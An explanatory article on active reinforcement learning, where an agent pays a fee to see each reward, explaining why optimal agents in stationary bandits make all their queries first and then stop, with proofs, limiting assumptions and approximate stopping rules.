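# Why reinforcement learning agents that pay to observe rewards ask early and then stop

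## What does it mean for an agent to pay to see its reward?

In active reinforcement learning (ARL), a program (the agent) sees the reward for an action only if it pays a fixed fee. As in other reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a high total reward. Standard methods assume that the agent sees every reward for free, which is reasonable when the reward is a video game score but not when a person has to judge each outcome.

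*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) introduces the problem with a medical trial of two treatments. The drugs cost little, but having doctors judge whether a treatment worked costs £5,000 a patient. After 200 patients, or £1 million of evaluation, the two treatments' average results are almost the same. Should the trial continue?

The usual methods for allocating patients cannot settle whether to pay for another evaluation, because they use only the estimated difference between the treatments and leave out the £5,000 fee. The answer also depends on how many patients are still to come, which the example doesn't specify. Suppose the better treatment is worth £10 more per patient. If 300 patients remain, picking the wrong treatment for them loses £3,000, which is less than the cost of a single evaluation, so the trial should stop measuring. If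 300,000 remain, the same mistake loses £3 million, and many more evaluations might be worth the money. After the measurements stop, patients still receive one drug or the other, and still recover or fail to, even though no doctor records it.

### Bandits, horizons and priors

The trial is a bandit, a repeated choice among the same options, each with an average reward that the agent does not know. Researchers call the options arms, after the lever on a slot machine, and each choice a pull. Here the arms are the two treatments, and a pull is treating one patient. Only what the agent has learned carries over from one pull to the next.

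In a Markov decision process (MDP), by contrast, an action yields a reward and moves the agent to a new state, which affects the rewards it can get later. A doctor who adjusts one patient's dose each week faces an MDP, because this week's dose changes the patient's condition next week. A bandit is an MDP with a single state.

The horizon, T, is the number of pulls the agent will have, and the agent knows it in advance. Rewards are stationary if their distributions do not change over time, though they can still be noisy. A drug that cures 60% of patients will cure some and not others, but its rewards are stationary as long as the cure rate stays at 60%.

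An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible reward functions before it makes any queries, where a query is a paid observation of the reward for the action just taken. Its posterior is the same set of probabilities after it has taken its queries into account. Consider a bandit with one familiar arm, which gives an average reward of 0.5, and one untried arm, which gives either 1 or 0. The agent thinks the untried arm's chance of giving a 1 is equally likely to be 80% or 20%, so it expects 0.5 from either arm. If it pulls the untried arm, queries, and sees a 1, then by Bayes' rule its probability that the chance is 80% rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the reward it expects from that arm rises to 0.68. If it sees a 0 instead, the expected reward falls to 0.32.

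A Bayes-optimal agent is one that achieves the highest expected return, with the expectation taken over its own prior. An agent that already knew the best arm would pull it every time and never query, so in hindsight every query is wasted. Bayes-optimality is a fairer standard because it requires only the best plan given the agent's initial uncertainty. It does not require the prior to be accurate, so an agent with a bad prior can be Bayes-optimal and still do badly.

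### What the agent pays for

Schulze and Evans write an ARL problem as a tuple $(S, A, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{R}, \tau, c)$. The first five entries make up an ordinary MDP with states $S$, actions $A$, a transition function $\mathcal{P}$ that gives the probabilities of the next state, a reward function $\mathcal{R}$ defined on state-action pairs, and a time horizon $\tau$. The sixth is the query cost $c > 0$. The agent starts out knowing everything except $\mathcal{P}$ and $\mathcal{R}$.

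At each step $t$ the agent picks a pair $(i_t, a_t)$. The second item is an ordinary action, and the first is 1 if the agent queries and 0 if it does not. The environment produces a reward $r_t$ and a next state in both cases. If $i_t = 1$, the agent sees $r_t$, and $r_t - c$ goes into its total. If $i_t = 0$, the agent sees a blank where the reward would have been, leaves its beliefs about rewards as they were, and the full $r_t$ goes into its total anyway. The return is therefore

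$$\text{Return} = \sum_{t} \left( r_t - c\, i_t \right),$$

with the sum running over every step up to the horizon.

The agent pays only to observe its reward, and it receives the reward whether or not it pays. Suppose it makes ten pulls, with a cost of $c = 0.5$ per query. Seven pulls give a reward of 1 and three give 0, and the agent queries only the first three pulls, seeing 1, 0 and 1. Its return is $7 - 1.5 = 5.5$, although it has seen only two of the seven rewards of 1 that it earned. If it had queried all ten pulls and otherwise acted the same way, it would have earned the same rewards, but its return would have been $7 - 5 = 2$.

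An agent receives the reward from every pull whether or not it queries, so a query is worth its fee only if it improves later choices. If unqueried pulls earned nothing, the agent would keep querying for as long as it expected the reward to exceed the fee, and what it learned would hardly matter. *Beyond Optimism* (2024), which treats ARL as one case of a wider class of problems with partly hidden rewards, gives an example in which the agent can push a button to switch on monitoring. It then sees its rewards but takes a penalty for the monitoring. An agent that knows the best policy walks to the rewarding cell with monitoring off and collects a reward it never sees.

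The definition also assumes that the agent can always observe the reward if it pays, which *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) contrasts with settings where some rewards are never observable at any price. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) further assumes, as simplifications, that the reward arrives immediately and that the agent can query only its current action, so the trial could not buy last month's evaluation. The first of these assumptions is demanding for the people involved, since somebody has to be on call to answer.

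### When asking is free and when it costs too much

At $c = 0$ the problem is an ordinary bandit. Seeing a reward cannot hurt the agent, so it may as well query every pull. It still has to pull an arm to learn about it, and may get less reward if that arm is the worse one. Schulze and Evans observe that when $c$ is positive but very small, an agent can still run a standard algorithm and query every pull.

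At the other extreme, the agent never asks and pulls the arm its prior favours until the horizon. This is the best policy when queries cost enough, as the bandit above shows. Without any information, the agent expects 0.5 per pull. If it knew the untried arm's true rate, it would pull that arm when the rate was 80% and the familiar arm otherwise, for an average of 0.65. Information is therefore worth at most 0.15 per pull, or 15 over a horizon of 100 pulls. If a single query costs more than 15, the agent does best by never asking.

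A cost is "high" here if it is large compared with everything the agent could still gain before the horizon. A cost can be much larger than the difference between two arms and still be low in this sense. If the arms differ by 0.6 per pull and 10,000 pulls remain, a fee of 5 is more than eight times the gap but a tiny fraction of the 6,000 at stake. Krueger and colleagues point out that when the fee is far larger than the gaps between arms, the bandit resembles best-arm identification, a well-known problem in which what matters is the quality of the arm the agent finally chooses. The rewards the agent gives up while testing are small compared with the fees.

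Between the extremes the agent has to choose which pulls to query. That is where the main result applies.

### Queries first, then none

In a bandit with stationary rewards and a known horizon, an agent can act optimally by making all its queries at the start and then repeating a single arm until the end.

The agent asks early and then stops because it learns nothing from a pull if it doesn't query the reward. At the next pull, it has the same information and less time to use any new information.

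Krueger and colleagues first stated the rule in a 2016 workshop paper, posted online in 2020, and supported it with roughly that one-sentence argument. Schulze and Evans (2018) tested whether a planning algorithm would find the rule in small bandits where they knew what form the right answer took. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with costly reward observations*, showed that any deterministic policy based only on past observations never queries again once it declines to, and they built algorithms around the remaining question of when to stop. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, proved the most general version, that for any policy, including randomised ones, there is a two-phase policy whose regret (the reward lost compared with always taking the best arm, plus query costs) is no higher on any bandit, even if some arms cost more to observe than others.

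The examples that motivate this work have shifted from patients towards human judges. Tucker and colleagues consider the moderation of short-lived online messages, where the system must decide at once and a person is needed to judge reliably whether it decided correctly. Schur and colleagues consider companies that test adverts, and people who rate the output of AI systems. They let the cost of seeing a reward vary by action because it does in such cases. Rating a short factual answer costs little, but checking a long mathematical derivation or a piece of code may require an expert.

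### Paying for states, and spending a budget

Two neighbouring problems look so much like this one that results drift between them, not always safely.

In ARL the agent sees the state for free and pays for the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs* (Nam, Fleming and Brunskill, 2021) defines a class of problems in which the agent pays to see the state. Its leading example is intensive care, where clinicians must decide when a laboratory test is worth ordering. The objective can look almost the same in both settings. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020), the agent maximises a "costed return", the discounted sum of rewards minus the observation costs.

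Agents that pay to observe rewards ask early and then stop, but the best behaviour is quite different when they pay to observe states. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*. An average reward is fixed, so the probability of measuring it falls to zero as the agent's estimate improves. A state keeps changing, partly at random, so the agent may have to keep measuring even when it has nothing left to learn about how the environment works. A doctor who knew exactly how a drug affects blood pressure would still not know a patient's blood pressure today.

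Papers also differ on what an agent earns when it skips a measurement. In *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023) report that most work on agents that pay to observe the state assumes the reward is still available on such steps. They think this is wrong, because an agent that has not measured cannot know the reward. In their own system, the agent receives a fixed amount for skipping a measurement, in place of the ordinary reward. ARL avoids the problem by separating the reward the agent earns from the reward it observes.

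A related problem replaces the price with a budget. Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021) study agents that can query the reward only a limited number of times but pay nothing per query, in *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*. They prove that these agents can still ask early without increasing their expected regret if there are no contexts (information about the current case that varies from round to round) and the reward is the only feedback. For any policy that makes at most $B$ queries in this setting, there is another that makes all $B$ in the first $B$ rounds and has the same expected regret.

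A fixed budget and a price per query lead to different decisions about how many queries to make. A trial with a grant for 200 evaluations, and no other use for the money, has no reason to leave any unused, however clear the result is after 40. A trial that can keep each unspent £5,000 has to decide after every patient whether the next evaluation is worth it. Under a budget, the interesting question tends to be where to use the queries. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) studies this question. One of its test environments has 16 states, so a budget of two labelled states allows 120 pairs. In its experiments, the choice of states strongly affected how good the resulting policy was, even with the same amount of feedback.

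Agents with a fixed budget don't always spend it early. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) studies a system that chooses among several language models to produce each response and has a fixed budget for evaluating them. Its method for models with different evaluation costs spreads the evaluations over the whole run, and a model that costs twice as much to evaluate is used twice as many times between evaluations.

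## Why does the optimal agent ask first and then stop for good?

An agent that pays for each query gains nothing by saving queries for later, as long as the rewards stay the same. Krueger and colleagues, Tucker and colleagues, and Schur and colleagues each argue for a version of this claim, but for different kinds of agent and under different assumptions. These differences matter in more complex bandits.

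### The same information and a shorter horizon

Krueger and colleagues argue that after skipping a query, the agent has the same information but fewer pulls left in which to use anything new it learns. If querying wasn't worth the fee with 60 pulls left, it can't be worth it with 59 or fewer, so once the optimal agent skips a query, it never queries again.

This also explains why the agent then repeats a single arm. Its estimates do not change after it stops querying, so the arm that looks best at that point will look best at every later pull. The only reason to pull an arm that looks worse is to learn about it, and that requires a query.

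Even though the optimal agent stops for good, a query can be worth more than the one before it. Schulze and Evans describe the value of information as falling over time until it no longer exceeds the constant fee. That is right once the agent has stopped querying, because only the horizon is changing. While the agent is still querying, a surprising result can raise the value. If the agent was nearly sure that a drug worked and then sees four failures in a row, it has more reason to pay for a fifth evaluation than it had for the first. The best number of queries therefore depends on the results, and the agent usually can't fix it in advance.

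The weak point is the claim that a shorter horizon can only lower the value of a query, which Krueger and colleagues cover in half a sentence. The claim is true when every pull counts equally, but it can fail when some pulls matter more than others. The proof comes from working out what the agent loses by delaying, which is easier after the other two arguments.

### A rule with no new input

Tucker and colleagues argue that an agent with a fixed, deterministic querying rule never queries again once it stops. Let $O_t$ be everything the agent has observed by pull $t$, and suppose the rule is a function $f(O_t)$. If $f$ returns "don't query", the agent observes nothing, so $O_{t+1} = O_t$. At the next pull, $f$ has the same input and returns "don't query" again, and the same holds for every later pull.

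An agent does not have to be optimal to stop for good. It needs no prior and no known horizon, and its rule for when to query can be a bad one. An agent that queries until it has seen two failures will stop for good just as surely as one that calculates the value of each query. This holds even when rewards change, because the rule still receives no new input after the agent stops, but in that case stopping for good is a defect. The argument shows how a certain class of rules behaves, but not whether an agent should use one.

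This argument doesn't cover rules that query on a schedule or at random. A rule that queries every tenth pull depends on the pull number, which keeps changing whether or not the agent learns anything. One baseline that Krueger and colleagues tested queries with probability $1/t$ at pull $t$. Over their 10,000 pulls, such a rule makes about ten queries on average, and the last two may be thousands of pulls apart.

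Tucker and colleagues' own adaptive rule also depends on the number of pulls remaining, $T - t$, and turns Krueger and colleagues' argument into a calculation. It estimates how much one more observation would reduce an upper bound on the regret per pull, multiplies that by $T - t$, and queries if the result is at least $c$. In a simple bandit, a pull without a query leaves the estimate unchanged while $T - t$ falls, so once the rule stops querying, it never starts again.

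### Rearranging any policy

In Lemma 1, Schur and colleagues prove that every policy has a two-phase counterpart, which asks first and then stops for good, that does no worse on any bandit. This holds even for policies that depend on the time step, randomize, or keep track of their own unqueried pulls.

They prove it by constructing the two-phase policy. Call the original policy $A$ and the new one $A'$. The new policy runs a simulated copy of $A$ and plays only part of what the copy does in the real bandit:

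1. At the start, $A'$ draws all the random numbers that $A$ would have used and keeps them, so the copy behaves as $A$ would have behaved.
2. It steps through the copy's pulls in order. When the copy queries an arm, $A'$ pulls that arm in the real bandit, pays the fee and passes the reward back to the copy.
3. When the copy pulls an arm without querying, $A'$ makes no real pull. It passes back a blank, which is all that $A$ would have seen, and writes the arm on a list.
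4. After $T$ simulated pulls, $A'$ has made $m$ real pulls and queried all of them. It picks one entry at random from the list of $T - m$ unqueried arms and pulls that arm until the horizon.

This method is called a coupling, because it ties two random processes together so that one can compare them piece by piece. The queried pulls match, since both policies query the same arms, pay the same fees and draw rewards from the same distributions. For the unqueried pulls, let $\Delta(x)$ be the reward that arm $x$ loses per pull compared with the best arm, and let $x_1, \dots, x_{T-m}$ be the arms on the list. The original policy loses the sum of their $\Delta$ values. The new policy pulls one random entry $T - m$ times, so on average it loses

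$$(T-m)\cdot\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{k=1}^{T-m}\Delta(x_k) \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{T-m}\Delta(x_k),$$

which is the same sum. Although the lemma promises only that the new policy is no worse, the proof shows that the two have exactly equal expected regret.

In the earlier example with the familiar and untried arms, suppose $A$ has 100 pulls. It spends 50 on the familiar arm, then pulls the untried arm once with a query. If it sees a 1, it stays with the untried arm for the last 49 pulls. Otherwise it goes back to the familiar one. The rearranged policy queries the untried arm at pull 1. If it sees a 1, its list has 50 entries for the familiar arm and 49 for the untried one, so it commits to the untried arm with probability 49/99.

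About half the time, the agent ignores the evidence it has just seen in favour of the untried arm. This random choice makes the guarantee hold on every bandit, including one where the untried arm gives a reward only 20% of the time and the 1 was luck. In that bandit, the original policy would have pulled the wrong arm 49 times, and $A'$ would pull it 99 times if it always followed the evidence.

The guarantee is about averages. The rearranged policy puts all 99 remaining pulls on one arm, so its total varies more from run to run than the original's. Someone who also cared about avoiding the worst outcomes might prefer the original.

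### What a delay costs

Lemma 1 shows that asking early is never worse. Averaging over the agent's prior shows why it is better. Let $M$ be the highest posterior mean at the current pull, the reward the agent expects if it pulls the arm that looks best. Suppose the agent plans a block of queries, and let $M'$ be the highest posterior mean after the block. The agent doesn't know $M'$ yet, but it can compute the expected value, $E[M']$.

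Now compare running the block immediately with pulling the favourite once and then running it. Both plans contain the same queried pulls and the same fees, and both end with the agent repeating whichever arm then looks best. They differ in a single pull. The delayed plan has an extra pull before the agent has learned anything, worth $M$. The immediate plan has an extra pull afterwards, worth $E[M']$ on average. Waiting $d$ pulls therefore costs

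$$d\,\left(E[M'] - M\right).$$

This can't be negative. Before the block, the agent expects the posterior mean of the arm that looks best to still be $M$ afterwards, because if it expected the estimate to rise or fall, it should already have changed it. It can still pull that arm after the block, so picking whichever arm then looks best is at least as good on average. In the example, a single query raises the expected reward of the best-looking arm from 0.5 to 0.59, so waiting 50 pulls to query loses 4.5 in expected reward.

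If a block of queries is worth its fees, every pull of delay loses something, because $E[M']$ is strictly higher than $M$. The two would be equal if no result could lead the agent to switch to an arm it expected to be better. In that case the queried pulls and the pulls after them would earn at most $M$ each on average, so the fees would buy nothing and the agent would do better to make no queries.

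The calculation uses a block of queries because a single query may look worthless. Krueger and colleagues point out that one more observation usually doesn't change which arm looks best, so an agent that values queries one at a time stops too soon.

The same calculation supplies the missing step in Krueger and colleagues' argument. A plan that starts with 59 pulls left gains less over never querying than the identical plan with 60 left, because the agent has one fewer pull on which to use what it learned. So if no plan was worth its fees with 60 pulls left, none is with 59. The calculation also covers schedules with several gaps between queries. The agent can close any gap by moving everything after it one pull earlier, which adds a pull at the end, when the agent knows most.

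### When the pulls never run out

Some problems have no final pull. Each pull counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that the total stays finite. An unqueried pull leaves the agent with the same beliefs and the same endless future, so the best choice at that pull is also best at the next. If that choice is to skip the query, the agent should skip it forever, for a total of $M/(1-\gamma)$.

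Suppose instead that starting to query now is worth $V$ in total, which is more than $M/(1-\gamma)$. Waiting one pull gives $M + \gamma V$. The loss from waiting is

$$V - (M + \gamma V) = (1-\gamma)\left(V - \frac{M}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

so a delay of one pull loses a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the plan's net gain. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 1% for each pull. The agent does save a little by paying its fees later, when they count for less, and the formula already includes that saving.

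Schur and colleagues' proof doesn't directly apply to the discounted case. They add up regret without discounting, and their rearrangement moves the fees to earlier pulls, where discounting would give them more weight.

Statisticians proved a similar result long before anyone studied agents that pay to see rewards. In *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, Berry and Fristedt (1979) study a choice between an arm with a known success rate and an arm with an unknown one, when the agent sees every result for free. The agent learns nothing from pulling the known arm, just as it learns nothing from a pull whose reward it doesn't query. They show that, if the weights on successive pulls are "regular", an agent that has pulled the known arm once should never go back to the unknown one. This generalised two results from 1956, one by Bradt, Johnson and Karlin for a fixed number of equally weighted pulls and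 one by Bellman for infinitely many discounted pulls.

*Prior Ordering and Monotonicity in Dirichlet Bandits* (2011) gives the definition of regular. If $S_j$ is the total weight of pull $j$ and all later pulls, the condition is

$$S_{j+1}^2 \ge S_j\, S_{j+2} \quad \text{for every } j.$$

Weights are regular if the share of the remaining weight left after each pull never rises from one pull to the next. Equal weights up to a fixed horizon are regular, and so is constant discounting, but weights that put one very important pull before many ordinary ones are not. A doctor with one critically ill patient and then 100 routine cases may do best to give the first patient the familiar drug and experiment afterwards. An agent that pays to observe rewards can be in the same position, because a query may require it to pull an arm that looks worse. The rule of asking first and then stopping should therefore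 assume equal weights, or at least regular ones.

### What breaks without each assumption

The rearrangement requires stationary rewards. It may move a query from pull 40 to pull 2, so a reward at pull 2 has to be as good a sample as a reward at pull 40, which isn't true if rewards change over time. Old evidence also goes out of date while the agent isn't querying, so the value of a query can rise between queries. The proof by Schur and colleagues also needs rewards to be independent from one pull to the next. If the doctor who judges outcomes is unusually harsh for a week, 20 evaluations bought in that week all share the error, and the agent would have done better to spread them out.

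Tucker and colleagues limit their argument to bandits without contexts, where the agent has the same options every round. If each pull concerns a new patient with a new medical history, the rule gets a new input at every pull, even when the agent never queries. Moving the queries to the start also fails. If the query at pull 40 was about a patient with a rare condition, the agent can't make it at pull 1, because that patient hasn't arrived yet.

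For this setting, Tucker and colleagues designed a rule that queries the current case when doing so would reduce uncertainty enough to justify the fee. They tested it on records from Yahoo's front page, where the system chooses a news article for each visitor. The rule performed as well as a regression model that trained on all the data without paying for any of it. A rule that made a fixed number of queries at the start did worse, because it queried more than it needed to. Agents that move between states face a similar difficulty, because they can't query a state before they reach it.

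Lemma 1 allows the fee to differ between arms but assumes it is constant over time. An agent that expects the fee to fall should wait $d$ pulls if the amount $s$ it expects to save on its whole block of queries is more than $d(E[M'] - M)$. This could easily happen when the evaluators are people. Krueger and colleagues suggest a fee that depends on the situation and that a person could set at the time. With such a fee, it would make sense for the agent to hold some of its queries until the evaluators are less busy.

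**No free information.** An agent that stops querying keeps the same beliefs only if unqueried pulls reveal nothing. If a patient who received the favoured drug phones the hospital to complain, the agent becomes less sure of its choice without having paid for a query, and a query that wasn't worth the fee before the call may now be worth it. Free information can also be a reason to wait at the start, if enough is coming to make some queries unnecessary.

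The proof assumes that the agent observes each reward immediately. If an evaluation takes six months, results arrive during pulls that the agent didn't query. It might buy 20 evaluations, treat patients with its current favourite until the results come in, and then buy 20 more if the two drugs look close. This ask-pause-ask schedule can be optimal. The simulation in the proof fails here because the copy can't make its next decision until the reward from its last query arrives. Chick, Forster and Pertile (2017), in *A Bayesian decision-theoretic model of sequential experimentation with delayed response*, work out the best experiment when outcomes arrive late and each sample costs money. Depending on the circumstances, the best plan is to run no experiment, to fix the sample size in advance, or to decide after each result whether to continue.

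The construction requires a known horizon $T$, because the simulated copy has to run through all $T$ pulls before $A'$ can commit to an arm. An agent that learns it has more time than it thought may also have good reason to start querying again. When the horizon is unknown, Tucker and colleagues guess one and double the guess whenever the agent outlasts it, keeping all the old data. Each doubling can restart the queries. In their Yahoo experiments, doubling didn't harm any algorithm's performance.

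The rule of asking first and then stopping requires that the agent's expected future not grow as it waits. The rule holds for endless discounted pulls because the future looks the same at every pull. It can fail in a trial that has a one-in-ten chance of continuing past its tenth patient and will run to 10,000 patients if it does. An agent that buys its evaluations at the start will, nine times out of ten, pay for information it can use on ten patients at most. If the fee is high, it does better to make no queries during the first ten patients and start only if the trial continues.

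### The shape of the schedule and its length

The argument does not assume a correct prior. Schur and colleagues construct $A'$ without using any information about which bandit it will face, and the two policies have equal expected regret on each bandit, not just on average under the agent's prior. The loss from delay is an average over the prior, so an agent with a bad prior will misestimate it. But the loss is not negative under any prior, so even an agent with badly mistaken beliefs will prefer to query first.

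A bad prior affects how long the agent queries and which arm it ends up with. Suppose the agent is almost certain that the untried arm is worse, when it is actually better. It may make no queries, or stop after a single unlucky 0, and then pull the wrong arm thousands of times, which can lose a lot of reward. Still, for any schedule that spreads its queries over the horizon, some two-phase policy does just as well on the same bandit. The agent needed to query for longer at the start or choose a different arm when it stopped querying, but it didn't need to check again later.

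When rewards change over time, an agent that asks first and then stops for good is not guaranteed to do as well as one that queries again later. A longer first phase doesn't solve this, because a thousand queries at the start give the agent no information about a change at pull 5,000.

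## How many queries are worth buying, and when is the answer none?

An optimal agent makes all its queries first, so its only decision about querying is how many to make, and sometimes the best number is zero.

The two-armed bandit from Schulze and Evans's 2018 experiments is small enough to work out by hand. Each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0, and each query subtracts 0.5 from the agent's total reward. The agent's prior for each arm's chance of giving 1 is a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, under which that chance is probably close to 0 or 1. The worked examples below do not come from their paper.

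### What one query is worth

A Beta(a, b) distribution has mean a/(a + b). Observing a reward of 1 adds 1 to a, and observing a reward of 0 adds 1 to b. Both arms start with an expected reward of 0.5, so an agent that never queries has an expected total reward of 0.5T over T pulls.

Suppose the agent queries its first pull and then stops. On that pull it expects a reward of 0.5 and pays 0.5, for a net of zero. A 1 raises its estimate of that arm to 1.5/2 = 0.75, and it stays. A 0 lowers the estimate to 0.25, and it switches to the other arm, which still looks like 0.5. Each result is equally likely, so the agent expects 0.625 from each of the remaining T − 1 pulls. Its gain over never asking is

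$$0.625\,(T-1) - 0.5\,T = 0.125\,(T-5).$$

The query breaks even at T = 5 and produces a net gain from T = 6. At T = 12 the gain is 0.875, which fits Schulze and Evans's remark that the Bayes-optimal agent would query at T = 12 but not at very short horizons. Each pull of delay reduces the gain by 0.125, so an agent with 40 pulls that waits until pull 21 to query loses 2.5 of the 4.375 it could have gained.

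The total gain from queries is also limited. An agent that knew both arms' true rates would always pull the better one. Two independent draws from this prior differ by 4/π² on average, and picking the better draw beats picking at random by half that gap, so perfect knowledge adds 2/π², or about 0.203, to the expected reward per pull. Since each query costs 0.5, the optimal agent can't make more than about 0.41T queries on average, which is 16 for a horizon of 40. The true number is lower because queries give noisy evidence and the agent never learns the rates exactly.

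As in the earlier example with the familiar and untried arms, the agent should never query if one fee exceeds this ceiling for the whole horizon. Here that test rules out querying only when T is 1 or 2, although no plan makes a profit until T = 6.

### Looking one query ahead

After the first query, a second has no value by itself, because neither result would give the agent a reason to switch arms. Suppose the agent saw a 1, so it now estimates the arms at 0.75 and 0.5. If it queries the better-looking arm again and sees a 0, that estimate falls to 0.5, level with the other arm. If it queries the other arm instead and sees a 1, that estimate rises to 0.75, again level. The same is true if the first result was a 0.

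An agent that values queries one at a time will therefore make one query and stop, even with a horizon of a million pulls. That query gains it 0.125 per pull, while perfect knowledge would gain it 0.203. Over 10,000 pulls, the agent forgoes more than 700 in expected reward to avoid a fee of 0.5.

A second query can pay if the agent plans what it will do next. After a first result of 1, it could query the same arm again, and if it sees a 0 (a chance of 1/4), query the other arm. At that point the arms are level at 0.5, and a query to the other arm gains 0.125 on each later pull. The gain from this plan is

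$$-0.5 + \tfrac{1}{4}\big(0.125\,(T-3) - 0.5\big),$$

which is positive once T is more than 23.

In some bandits, an agent that considers only one query at a time never buys the first. This happens when a known arm has a mean reward of 0.7, an unknown arm has a uniform prior (every success rate equally likely, so a mean of 0.5), and each query has a fee of 0.1. One success raises the estimate for the unknown arm only to 2/3, which is still below 0.7, so a single query can't change the agent's choice. At any horizon, that query loses 0.3, which is the 0.1 fee plus 0.2 in expected reward from pulling the arm that looks worse.

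Suppose the agent queries the unknown arm once, and queries it a second time only if the first result is 1. If both results are 1, its estimate for the unknown arm rises to 3/4, which is enough to switch to that arm. Otherwise, it goes back to the known arm.

| Step | Chance | Gain over the known arm | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First query | 1 | 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Second query, after a 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 − 0.1 − 0.7 ≈ −0.133 | −0.067 |
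| Remaining pulls, after two 1s | 1/3 | 0.05 per pull | (T − 2)/60 |

The total is positive when T is greater than 24. If the agent can also make a third query after two successes, to check that they weren't luck, the plan is worthwhile from T = 19. The third query makes the first two more valuable because it guards against a bad commitment.

*Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (2007) uses the same idea to decide when to stop paying for labelled data. At each point, the algorithm estimates the cost of the best procedure that takes at most k more samples, for every k up to a limit. It stops only if none of these procedures has a lower estimated cost than stopping immediately. It ignores what it has already paid for earlier samples. Looking further ahead can improve the decision but takes more computation.

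### Working backwards to the exact answer

A computer can find the best plan exactly by starting at the end. For arms that pay 1 or 0, the agent's beliefs depend only on how many 1s and 0s it has seen from each arm. In a state with $n$ pulls left, let $M$ again be the highest posterior mean, $\mu_a$ the posterior mean of arm $a$, and $V_a^{+}$ and $V_a^{-}$ the values of the states that follow a 1 or a 0 from that arm. Then the value of the current state is

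$$V = \max\Big\{\, nM,\;\; \max_a \big[\, \mu_a - c + \mu_a V_a^{+} + (1-\mu_a)\, V_a^{-} \,\big] \Big\}.$$

The agent can either stop querying and repeat its favourite arm, or query whichever arm is most useful to observe. A state's value is zero when no pulls remain, so the computer fills in the states with one pull left, then two, and so on back to the start. This method is called dynamic programming, or backward induction.

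The Bayes-optimal policy becomes hard to compute as the number of states grows. With $k$ arms there are $2k$ counts to track, and Krueger and colleagues put both the number of states and the running time at order $T^{2k}$ for $T$ pulls. Two arms and 40 pulls, the longest horizon in Schulze and Evans's 2018 bandit returns, give exactly 135,751 states, which a laptop can handle easily. Schulze and Evans describe the Bayes-optimal policy as hard to compute and compare their algorithm with a rougher standard, but they could have computed it at this size. With 10,000 pulls, two arms give about 4 × 10¹⁴ states, and six arms about 2 × 10³⁹.

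The calculation also has to be redone if the fee or the horizon changes, because when the agent should stop depends on both, as well as on its beliefs. *CC-AOS* (2026) addresses this problem for systems that buy observations one at a time before making a final decision. It trains one model on many combinations of cost and horizon so that the model can also handle combinations that were not in its training data.

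Krueger and colleagues explain that no rule that scores each arm separately and queries the one with the highest score, as many bandit algorithms do, can be optimal here, because the choice between two arms can depend on the value of a third. The example with the known arm gives a sense of why. If the known arm gave a reward of 0.6 instead of 0.7, a single success would be enough to make the agent switch, and the first query would be worth much more, even though the unknown arm is the same.

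### Three rules for stopping

Since the exact answer is out of reach for long horizons, researchers use rules that approximate it. Three of them make different compromises.

Krueger and colleagues proposed the mind-changing cost heuristic, which compares the cost of changing the agent's mind with what a wrong choice could lose. It first estimates how many queries in a row would bring the runner-up level with the favourite:

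$$\hat{m} = \max\Big\{1,\; \big\lceil 2 \min_i \big((n_i+1)\,\hat{\Delta}_i\big)^2 \big\rceil\Big\}.$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of queries the agent has made on arm $i$, and $\hat{\Delta}_i$ is how far that arm's estimated reward is behind the favourite's. If the runner-up is 0.1 behind after 19 queries, $\hat{m}$ is 8. The agent then queries if $c\,\hat{m}$ is less than $\alpha$ times the regret it expects from committing to the favourite now, where $\alpha$ is a setting that controls how readily it queries. With a fee of $c = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent in this example would query only if it expected more than 160 in regret from committing.

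The rule was tested on six arms over 10,000 pulls with a fee of 2. The best arm had an average reward of 0.7 and the next best 0.5. The rule's average regret was slightly lower than that of a standard algorithm that stopped querying at a preset time, and the rule was much less sensitive to its setting. Across different fees, it never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more consistent than any of the alternatives.

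The Fixed-N rule of Tucker and colleagues chooses the number of queries in advance. It starts from an ordinary bandit algorithm whose regret over $n$ observed pulls is at most $K\sqrt{n}$, where $K$ is a constant that depends on the algorithm. The average regret per pull is then at most $K/\sqrt{n}$. If the agent does no worse per pull after it stops querying, its total regret, including fees, is at most

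$$cn + \frac{TK}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

More queries raise the first term and lower the second. The sum is smallest at

$$n = \left(\frac{TK}{2c}\right)^{2/3}.$$

The optimal number of queries therefore quadruples when the horizon grows eightfold, and falls to a quarter when the fee grows eightfold. At this optimum, fees make up a third of the bound, and reward lost by choosing the wrong arms makes up the rest.

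The formula can set the number of queries far too high because $K$ comes from a worst-case guarantee. For the algorithm that Tucker and colleagues used, with two arms, a fee of 1 and 10,000 pulls, $K$ is about 37 and $n$ is about 3,200. The number of queries would be the same whether the arms differed by 0.01 or by 0.9.

For the 2018 bandit with a horizon of 40, the formula gives 101 queries, so the agent would query every pull and pay 20 in fees. That is as much as an agent that never queries expects to earn. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) tested their rules on this bandit in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations Supplementary Material*. With the usual settings, the rules did worse than picking arms at random. Fixed-N became competitive only when the researchers raised one setting, nominally the probability that the guarantee fails, to values such as 50, which are impossible for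 a probability.

Their third option, Worth-it-Width, adapts to the results. Suppose two arms differ by $\Delta$ per pull. Telling them apart reliably takes about $8\log(2T/\delta)/\Delta^2$ queries, where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of error, while choosing the wrong one loses $T\Delta$. For small enough gaps the queries cost more than the mistake. With $k$ arms, the gap at which the agent should stop caring is

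$$w = \left(\frac{8c\,\log(2kT/\delta)}{T}\right)^{1/3}.$$

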